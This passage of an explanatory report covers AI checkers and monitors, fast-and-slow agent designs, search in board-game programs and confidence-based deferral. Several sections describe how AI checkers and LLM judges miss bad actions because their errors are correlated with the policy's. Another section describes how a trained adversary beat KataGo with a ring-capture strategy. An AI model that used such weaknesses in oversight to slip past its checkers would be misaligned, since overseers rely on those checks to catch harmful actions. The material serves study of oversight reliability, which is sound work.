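His results also show that m depends on the model being checked as well as on the checker. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. On one of the two sets of programming tasks, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

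This fits the earlier finding that weak models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Suppose 90% of the weak model's drafts and 10% of the strong model's are wrong, and the checker raises no false alarms. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but an engineer who had measured m on the weak model and assumed it would stay at 1.5% would have predicted that only about 0.2% of the strong model's accepted programs were wrong.

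For checkers that give a score, Iyengar found that the effect disappeared once he reset the pass mark for each model. A pass/fail test has no pass mark to reset, so engineers need to measure m again whenever they change the policy.

### Checkers that miss the same things

Adding a second checker can reduce m. If two checkers each miss 20% of bad actions, and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad actions get past both. But if the second checker misses half of what the first missed, 10% get past both, so 10 of the 100 bad actions in the earlier example get through instead of 4.

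Two checkers can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some bad actions are harder to spot. Suppose that 3 out of every 35 bad actions look harmless to any checker, and that each checker has an independent one-in-eight chance of missing each of the other 32. On average, one checker then misses 7 of the 35, or 20%, and two checkers both miss 3.5, or 10%. A third checker reduces this to 8.8%, and adding more can't reduce it below about 8.6%.

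*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately by people fail independently. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

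Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, they tested for an angle of 0 degrees between them but not 180.

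Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs and said that voting could still be useful. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs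 from several agent systems, although no program written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

They also tested every possible group of three programs, using a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. But a single bad program had caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at overruling one bad program. Voting did not remove the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. If three programs each failed on 419 inputs in a million, independently of one another, their majority vote would be wrong about once in two million inputs.

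A broader test had a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

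When one language model checks another, the benefit depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For a set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

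The chance figures are a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the models had learned their mistakes from the same data. But it does raise the miss rate of any checker that answers the question itself and accepts a matching answer, whatever the cause. For such a checker,

m = (how often it is wrong when the policy is wrong) × (how often their wrong answers match).

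If the first factor is 40%, m is 13% with random matching and 24% with 60% agreement. Kim and colleagues found this bias when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias also extends to similar models from other companies. They measured similarity as

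(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for how accurate the models were. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

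Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. All these figures come from old models answering questions with known answers. Later studies with newer judges have found much the same pattern.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

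9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. "Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different kind of task, where judges chose the better of two responses.

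Asking more judges sometimes helps. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models, using up to nine calls to a randomly chosen judge for each answer. On a set of difficult science questions, a majority vote of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did, and also accepted more of the right ones. On a set of maths problems, the majority vote accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single call. A third of the wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted.

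Using a different kind of checker also helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gain little from checking their own answers and often gain more from a checker in another model family. The gain shrinks as the two models' answers become more alike. But checkers with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge, and the language models also made nearly all of one such judge's confident mistakes.

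Multiplying two checkers' separate miss rates usually underestimates how often both miss the same bad action. An engineer therefore has to run both checkers on the same set of bad actions and count the ones that both miss.

### When checking is easier than producing

Many people expect checkers to work well because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. If most tasks were like this, a simple checker could supervise a much more capable policy.

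Complexity theory has a precise version of this idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

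This doesn't show that checking an agent's action is easy. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so applying the conjecture to a real task assumes that its solutions are quick to check. The conjecture also concerns exact checks and the hardest cases, and it gives no miss rate for an approximate checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can produce solutions by testing candidates one at a time, so the difference between producing and checking a solution is the amount of search required. If the checker can only estimate quality, choosing the answers it scores highest improves quality on average but guarantees nothing.

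Producing an acceptable output can even be easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but it can still be hard to say exactly where its edge is. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. A checker can avoid this problem by rejecting whatever it can't verify, or by requiring the policy to supply a proof. Either method causes more false alarms.

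Mathematical proofs are the best case for checkers, because a formal proof checker can confirm every step. Unit tests are also quick to run, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, so 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed them. For ordinary written mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked models to judge each step of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, because the two shares would be equal for a model that simply approved every step. For facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models checked better than they produced only when their exposure to the facts in training fell within a certain range.

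The alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests using one model to help people check another. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he argues that a person who would struggle to find a bug in a large program can much more easily confirm one that a model points out. This should reduce the miss rate, but only for the bugs that the model reports. One input that makes a program fail is enough to show that it has a bug, but showing that it has none means ruling out every such input, and for many problems of this kind computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists. A safety checker usually has the harder job, because it has to establish that an action will do no serious harm.

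More computation may not help when the harm depends on what happens later. Suppose an office agent proposes to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. A checker can quickly confirm that the command is valid and that the files are old, but it can't tell from the command whether an auditor will ask for one of them next spring. That depends on the company's contracts and plans, and an agent that has worked with the files for months may know more about those contracts and plans than the checker. The agent could also leave any doubtful folder alone, whereas the checker has to judge whatever command it receives.

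## Experiments in board games: adding search to a learned policy

A slow layer that judges actions by their later consequences has to predict those consequences. In a board game it can do this exactly, because the rules determine which position follows each move. Comparing the same trained network with and without a planner also gives researchers an unusually clean measurement of what the planner adds.

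### How the network and the search work together

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Always playing the most probable move would use the network as a fast policy with no planner.

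The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many short simulations. Each simulation has three steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once, giving it a value and a probability for each next move.
3. The program adds the new value to the running average for every move on the path.

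In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In matches, it played the move that the simulations visited most often.

In the first step, the program always follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + N).

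Here P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits to three moves.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The next simulation follows B. Suppose it reaches a strong reply for the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at only 0.10. B's average falls to (4 × 0.55 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.46. The totals are now 0.71 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.51 for C, so the simulation after that follows A.

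The formula saves computation by neglecting moves to which the policy gives very low probability. If an unvisited move has a P of 0.001 and a starting Q of 0, and the best alternative's Q stays at 0.5, the search first tries the move after about 250,000 simulations. This works well as long as the neglected moves really are bad.

A good policy lets the search examine far fewer positions and still play well. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same design, under the name AlphaZero, to chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

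### What the search added

AlphaGo Zero's raw network played in a tournament alongside the full system, which had five seconds per move. The raw network earned an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full system 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means a 75% chance of winning, so a gap of 2,130 points, taken literally, means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. That figure is extrapolated from games against other programs, but search clearly made the system much stronger.

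Both players used the same network, so the gap measures what search adds during play but excludes what it had already added during training. The raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, and much of the raw network's strength came from learning from searches during training.

### Teaching the policy what the search found

Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower or larger one. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) repeat distillation in a loop they call expert iteration. The network plays against itself to generate positions, and a slow search selects moves for each one. The network then trains on the search results, and the improved network guides the next round of searches.

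The researchers tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained their first network on 400,000 decisions made by a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network then won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any searching itself. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of games against the plain one. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations instead would have helped much less, since that won only 56% of games against the original.

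Later in training, the fast networks comfortably beat the slow searches from earlier rounds. The final system also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75% of games when each ran 10,000 simulations per move. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but the researchers could not obtain it.

A network trained to copy how the search divided its visits among all the moves was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained to copy only the move the search chose, although both predicted that move about equally well. Anthony and colleagues explain that training on visit shares penalises a mistake less when two moves are almost equally good, so training concentrates on the decisions that matter.

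AlphaGo Zero's developers arrived at the same loop independently and ran it with about 100,000 times as much computation. Their network trains to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large weights. The first term compares the predicted value v with the actual result z. The second compares the policy's probabilities p with the search's visit shares π. In the example above, had the search stopped after 17 visits, training would have moved the policy from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 towards 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06.

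### Strong chess without a search

A network that can learn what a search finds may eventually be able to do without the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the 15 billion scores. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the one with the highest score.

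The researchers also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of similar design. The tournament's ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings above.

| Player | Policy alone | Best predicted score, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's scores | – | 2,299 | – |
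| Stockfish, as used to produce the scores | – | – | 2,711 |

On the chess site Lichess, the new network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because humans often resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

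Such mistakes are easy to overlook in an average score. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and Stockfish solved 99.8%, a gap of only 4.4 percentage points, but the network failed 23 times as often.

The network also needed outside help. Its input is only the current position, so it cannot detect when a repeated position is about to produce a draw, and the researchers added a rule for that. It also played indecisively in winning positions, where many moves received nearly the top score. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish, a slower layer that searches ahead, to confirm these scores and choose among the moves.

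Later networks have narrowed the gap further. Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team adapted the network's design to chess in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this kind outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation. One such network found the only drawing move in a position where the defender has to build a fortress. Another test position required a long king march that a grandmaster had once played.

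These results suggest that how much a policy can do without slow search depends partly on its training. Playing "without search" is also a matter of degree, since the network that learned from Stockfish compares every legal move, typically about 30, before choosing one. An agent's reliance on planning can also change as it learns. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) trained a fast policy on a planner's output in navigation tasks, and the agent came to rely on the fast policy alone.

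Distilling a planner into a network makes decisions harder to audit, and auditability is one reason to want a separate planner. After a bad move, an investigator can examine the record of continuations that a search compared, but a network that has learned to give the same answer leaves no such record. A proof about the original planner also would not automatically cover the network, which only approximates the planner's answers.

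### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A planner that greatly improves average play may still do little to prevent particular mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a network and a search much as AlphaGo Zero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

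The adversary, which loses to human amateurs, won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet it lost 97% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% with a million simulations and 72% with ten million, although each of these last two rates comes from only 50 games. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

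The adversarial policy wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether such rings are safe. For most of a losing game, it gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion simulations.

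The search inherits this error because it relies on the same network to judge who is winning until a simulation reaches the end of the game. Suppose that 4,000 of 4,096 simulations stop at positions that the network wrongly values at 0.95, while 96 reach the capture and score −1. The average is still 0.90. Averaging would cancel the errors if some were too high and others too low, but here they are all too high. The policy can add to the problem by giving the crucial moves such low probabilities that the search seldom tries them. More simulations do help, but the search must find the capture before it can start returning to it more often.

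Searching with 32 simulations per move was enough to remove a simpler weakness. An earlier adversary had won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too soon, which let the adversary end the game while ahead. Search probably fixed this because two consecutive passes end a game of Go, so looking two moves ahead gives the true result from the rules, without the network's estimate.

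KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by adding ring positions to its training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also ran nine rounds of their own training, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The table shows how often each version lost to the adversary trained against it.

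| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins at 4,096 simulations | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Sixteen times as much search roughly halved the losses in one case and reduced them by about a quarter in the other two. Search worked much better against some other attacks. One new adversary beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. So a planner's results against one opponent are a poor guide to how well it will protect against the next.

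Tseng and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a different kind of network, which lost 78% of games to a ring attack even with 65,536 simulations. The original network design is therefore an unlikely cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots and so gets little practice at exploiting them. The original adversary also won a few games against two other superhuman programs without any training against them, and a human expert learned to beat several programs with the same strategy. These errors are correlated across separately trained programs, as well as between a policy and its planner.

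### What board games leave out

AlphaGo Zero's search used the exact rules of Go, including the legal moves in every position and a correct way to score finished games. A planner for a delivery robot crossing a yard with a child in it has no equivalent information. The large gain from search in Go is therefore weak evidence that a planner will help as much elsewhere.

The failures are more informative, because Go should have been an easy case. Tseng and colleagues point out that the programs were far better than any human on average, that an opponent could affect them only through legal moves, and that even a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack. But the experiments measure how badly a program can do against an opponent trained to beat it, so we can learn little from them about how often it would fail in ordinary use. People had played against KataGo and studied with it for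 years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. An agent that reads messages from strangers may face opponents trained to beat it, but a robot in a private yard probably won't.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

Where no rules specify what each action will lead to, developers can train a network to predict it. A planner that uses such a learned world model chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome, but that plan may look best only because the prediction is wrong. If the robot's model labels the flower bed as paving, a route across it will look like a short cut.

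Comparing more plans can make this worse, even though more search reduced KataGo's losses. Suppose the model makes 1% of routes look better than any real route could be, and that these errors are independent. A planner that compares 10 routes has about a 10% chance of choosing a false short cut. With 100 routes the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) deliberately searches for errors in networks that learned chess only by predicting moves in recorded games. One adversary plays the legal moves after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another version estimates the board position from the network's internal activity and picks the moves that make the estimate most wrong. Planning has a similar effect, though not by design, when a model's errors make bad plans look good.

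A learned model can still be useful for planning. Labiosa and Hanna note that world models, like fast policies, are limited by their training data, but cite earlier evidence that world models handle unfamiliar situations better than such policies do. Developers can also train several models and make the planner avoid plans for which their predictions differ, though this gives no protection when all the models wrongly classify the flower bed as paving.

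## When the slow part is called, and what happens while it thinks

If an agent's surroundings can change while its slow layer runs, its designers have to decide when to run that layer and what the agent does until it finishes. For example, if a language model takes 9 seconds to plan the next move of a robot in a yard, a child cycling at 3 m/s covers 27 m before the plan is ready. A Go program can search for longer without this problem because the position stays the same while it searches.

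The slow layer can run at fixed intervals. It can run continuously in parallel with the fast policy, which uses the slow layer's latest result. Or it can stay idle until a switch rule calls it because the policy's confidence is low, the agent has stopped making progress, or a monitor has detected a failure.

The choice affects how old a plan can be. Suppose each plan takes t seconds to compute and a new computation starts every P seconds. A plan reflects the yard as it was when its computation began, so it is t seconds old when the robot starts to follow it and t + P seconds old when the next plan replaces it. If t and P are both 0.1 s, the robot never acts on a plan more than 0.2 s old. If a 9-second planner starts again each time it finishes, the robot follows plans that are between 9 and 18 s old. A switch rule saves most of this computation but sets no upper limit on a plan's age, because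 it may not call the planner when it should.

### Talking while another model thinks

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a parallel design called Talker-Reasoner, used in a chatbot that coaches people about sleep. A fast model, the Talker, replies to the user, while a slow one, the Reasoner, looks up resources, writes plans and keeps a record of the user's goals and problems. The Talker reads the latest version of this record and usually replies without waiting for an update.

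In one example, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The record still placed the conversation in an early phase, so the Talker improvised a generic plan, which the researchers call a snap judgement. Their remedy is to make the Talker wait whenever the record places the conversation in the planning phase. But the Reasoner also writes the phase in the record, so the remedy can fail when the user has just asked for a plan and the record is out of date. The published evidence consists of example conversations, with no measurements of speed or quality.

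### Deciding whether thinking is worth the cost

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes the SOFAI architecture. The paper calls the architecture's switch rule a metacognitive module because it assesses the agent's own decisions. A fast solver always proposes a solution and reports its confidence. The module then works in two stages.

1. It accepts the proposal immediately if too little time or memory remains for more thought, or if the confidence is high enough given the reward at stake.
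2. Otherwise, it uses records of past decisions to estimate how well each solver would do. It calls the slow solver only if the expected gain in reward is greater than the expected cost of running it.

The module values the fast solver's proposal by multiplying the expected reward by the solver's confidence. It is therefore less likely to call the slow solver when the fast one is overconfident. When time is short, the module accepts the fast solution no matter how doubtful it is.

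*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on simulated grids. The agent had to find a hidden goal, losing 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, such as entering a forbidden cell. The table gives averages over 500 trips on each of 10 grids, with a fast solver that chose a quarter of its moves at random.

| | Computing time per trip | Reward | Moves |
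|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI earned a better reward than either solver alone, perhaps because the fast solver could learn from the slow solver's moves, but results varied widely between trips. With a fast solver that never moved at random, SOFAI needed 16.3 moves on average, more than the slow solver alone. At the most cautious setting, the module called the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and broken constraints fell from 1.75 per trip to 0.94. SOFAI still broke almost one constraint per trip even though nothing else in the grid moved while the solver worked.

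SwiftSage, a 2023 system, has a simpler switch rule. According to *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), a small model trained on demonstrations acts by default, and the system calls a large language model after events such as a lack of reward or an invalid action. In its developers' tests on simulated science tasks, SwiftSage averaged about 85 out of 100, compared with about 45 for Reflexion, a method that used a large model throughout. Triggers like these don't depend on the small model's confidence, but they respond only after something has gone wrong.

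### Deferring when confidence is low

In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes each action, and a large model makes the decision instead if the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The software calculates that uncertainty from the probabilities the small model assigned to the words of the action. In simulated household tasks, the small model, Qwen3-80B, succeeded about 68% of the time on its own, and the large one, GPT-5.2, succeeded 78% of the time. With the best measure of uncertainty, the pair succeeded 81% of the time, and the large model made only about 15% of the decisions.

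Deferring to the large model at random reached 77%, so most of the improvement came from using that model, not from choosing when to use it. Even the best uncertainty signal was only moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. This means that a randomly chosen right decision had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

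Another language model judged more than a third of the small model's steps wrong, so deferring 15% of steps would catch fewer than half of the wrong ones even if the switch rule chose perfectly. The agent could still succeed because many of these errors were detours, such as going back to the same room. Piatrashyn and colleagues also set the threshold to produce a chosen number of calls to the large model, which does not guarantee that the rule catches any particular share of the wrong steps.

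Deferral can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. He and Feng (*When to Think Deeply*, 2026) trained a switch rule for maths problems based on both the question and the fast model's answer. The rule called the slow model on 410 of 5,000 problems and raised accuracy from 47.9% to 48.9%, a net gain of 51 right answers. The slow model corrected a wrong answer in 27% of these calls, or about 111 times, so it must also have replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. Calling the slow model on 410 randomly chosen problems instead lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

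### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the decisions it makes with 70% confidence. But a switch rule also needs the model to be less confident about its wrong decisions than about its right ones.

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which decisions to defer. Another policy reports 30% confidence when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but deferring every decision below 25% confidence would catch all of its mistakes and none of its correct decisions.

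Bailo, an independent researcher, found a similar mismatch in October 2026 using Doom, a game in which the player fights through a maze to reach an exit. He tested small decision models that choose in one quick step from a list of options, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. The models answered 600 questions about what to do next and 300 about which weapon to use, all taken from games not used for training. An answer counted as right if it agreed with hand-written rules.

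On the 600 questions about what to do next, the two best-calibrated models with no training on the game had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70. The base version of Laya was less well calibrated but scored 0.89. The two most accurate models scored about 0.6.

Laya's high AUROC came mostly from the difference between two kinds of question. The model was right on 98% of the questions where the correct answer was to fight and on none where it was to leave, and it was more confident on the first kind. When Bailo compared only questions of the same kind, the model's AUROC fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Its confidence could therefore be used to identify the kinds of situation it handled badly, but not which of its decisions to fight were mistakes.

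### What deferral achieved in Doom

Laya's confidence was still useful for deferral, because its accuracy varied so much between situations. Alone, it agreed with the rules on 56% of the questions about what to do next, and a slower reasoning model agreed on 69%. Deferring a random 30% of Laya's decisions should therefore give an accuracy of about

0.56 + 0.3 × (0.69 − 0.56) ≈ 0.60.

Deferring the least confident 30% gave 0.75, a gain of 0.15 over random deferral. But Bailo had chosen the model and the 30% rate using the same questions. When he repeatedly chose them on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain fell to 0.13 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.18).

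The questions had also listed their options in a fixed order, which helped some models. When the options were shuffled, the gain was 0.08 (interval 0.02 to 0.14), and the combination did slightly worse than the reasoning model alone. With the options in their original order, deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random for the two most accurate models.

The reasoning model had as long as it needed for these questions. In a real game, Laya makes two decisions a second, so deferring 30% of them to a model that takes 9 seconds would require five or six copies of it running at once. Bailo therefore let one plan guide many decisions. His switch rule called the reasoning model when confidence stayed low or when Laya seemed stuck, such as after 15 seconds without reaching new ground. The game continued while the reasoning model ran.

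No version reached the exit in 33 three-minute games. The table shows averages for two versions of Laya. In the "fixed order" games, the same switch rule triggered an order to explore instead of a call to the reasoning model.

| Version of Laya | What the switch rule triggered | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-decisions | Nothing | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Typed-decisions | A plan from the reasoning model | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
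| Typed-decisions | A fixed order to explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Base | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base | A plan from the reasoning model | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Base | A fixed order to explore | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

The base version stood still when it played alone. The switch rule got it moving, but a fixed order did this at least as well as a plan. The reasoning model may have helped mainly by reducing deaths, but each row covers only three games, so the difference could be due to chance.

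Closed doors caused all 25 plan failures in the three versions that differed only in their switch rule. The game's report included a suggestion to open the door, but the reasoning model chose to do so only once. In 17 cases it wrote that the door needed a key. Bailo's prompt included a note, useful on another map, that some doors need keys, and the description of the game did not show whether a door was locked.

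This is a small study by one researcher on one map. The results from the 900 questions are more reliable than those from the games, but they measure agreement with rules that never count exploring as correct, and in the games the agent often needed to explore.

### Learning when to plan

The switch rules in ReDAct and the Doom games use thresholds that people designed. In July 2026, Labiosa and Hanna instead used reinforcement learning to train a rule that chooses between an immediate action and a short, medium or long plan. The agent had to reach a goal as quickly as possible in five simulated tasks. Each action took one unit of time, and each step of planning took half a unit.

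| Task | Time with the learned rule | Time with the best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Moving freely around obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 |

The fast policy consisted of four networks. The switch rule received the uncertainty in their combined output, the distance to the goal, its own last choice and a short history of all three. Labiosa and Hanna withheld the state of the task itself because a rule trained on it could have become unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the fast policy.

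Removing the uncertainty signal raised the average time from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. History mattered most in the box-pushing task, where a wrong push can make the task impossible. A good switch rule therefore needs to track both the agent's current confidence and whether it is making progress.

The agent planned less under this rule when the researchers made its actions unreliable. With a small amount of noise, the share of immediate actions rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. Errors accumulated because the agent had to follow each plan to the end. The other conditions favoured planning, since the planner had a perfect model of the task and nothing moved while it worked. The study shows that an agent can learn to balance speed against quality, but it doesn't test what happens if a new obstacle appears halfway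 through a plan.

### Robots that run at two speeds

Many recent robots combine a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, with a faster network that controls the motors. The vision-language model selects a task, such as "pick up the cup", and the faster network turns it into movement.

Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, ran its large model 7 to 9 times a second and its fast network 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 ran its two models 10 and 120 times a second, respectively. Google's Gemini Robotics put a larger model in the cloud and a lighter one on the robot. The combined system took about a quarter of a second to respond to a new image, but sent 50 actions a second by producing several at once. Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot called its large model about once a second and also whenever somebody spoke to the robot.

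Later systems divided the work in other ways. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 used a single network to write the next subtask and then produce the movements. Helix 02, announced in January 2026, added a network that runs 1,000 times a second to control balance and posture. Dong and colleagues report another change in 2026, with general-purpose models now often using a trained robot policy as a tool and deciding when to start it, stop it or try something else.

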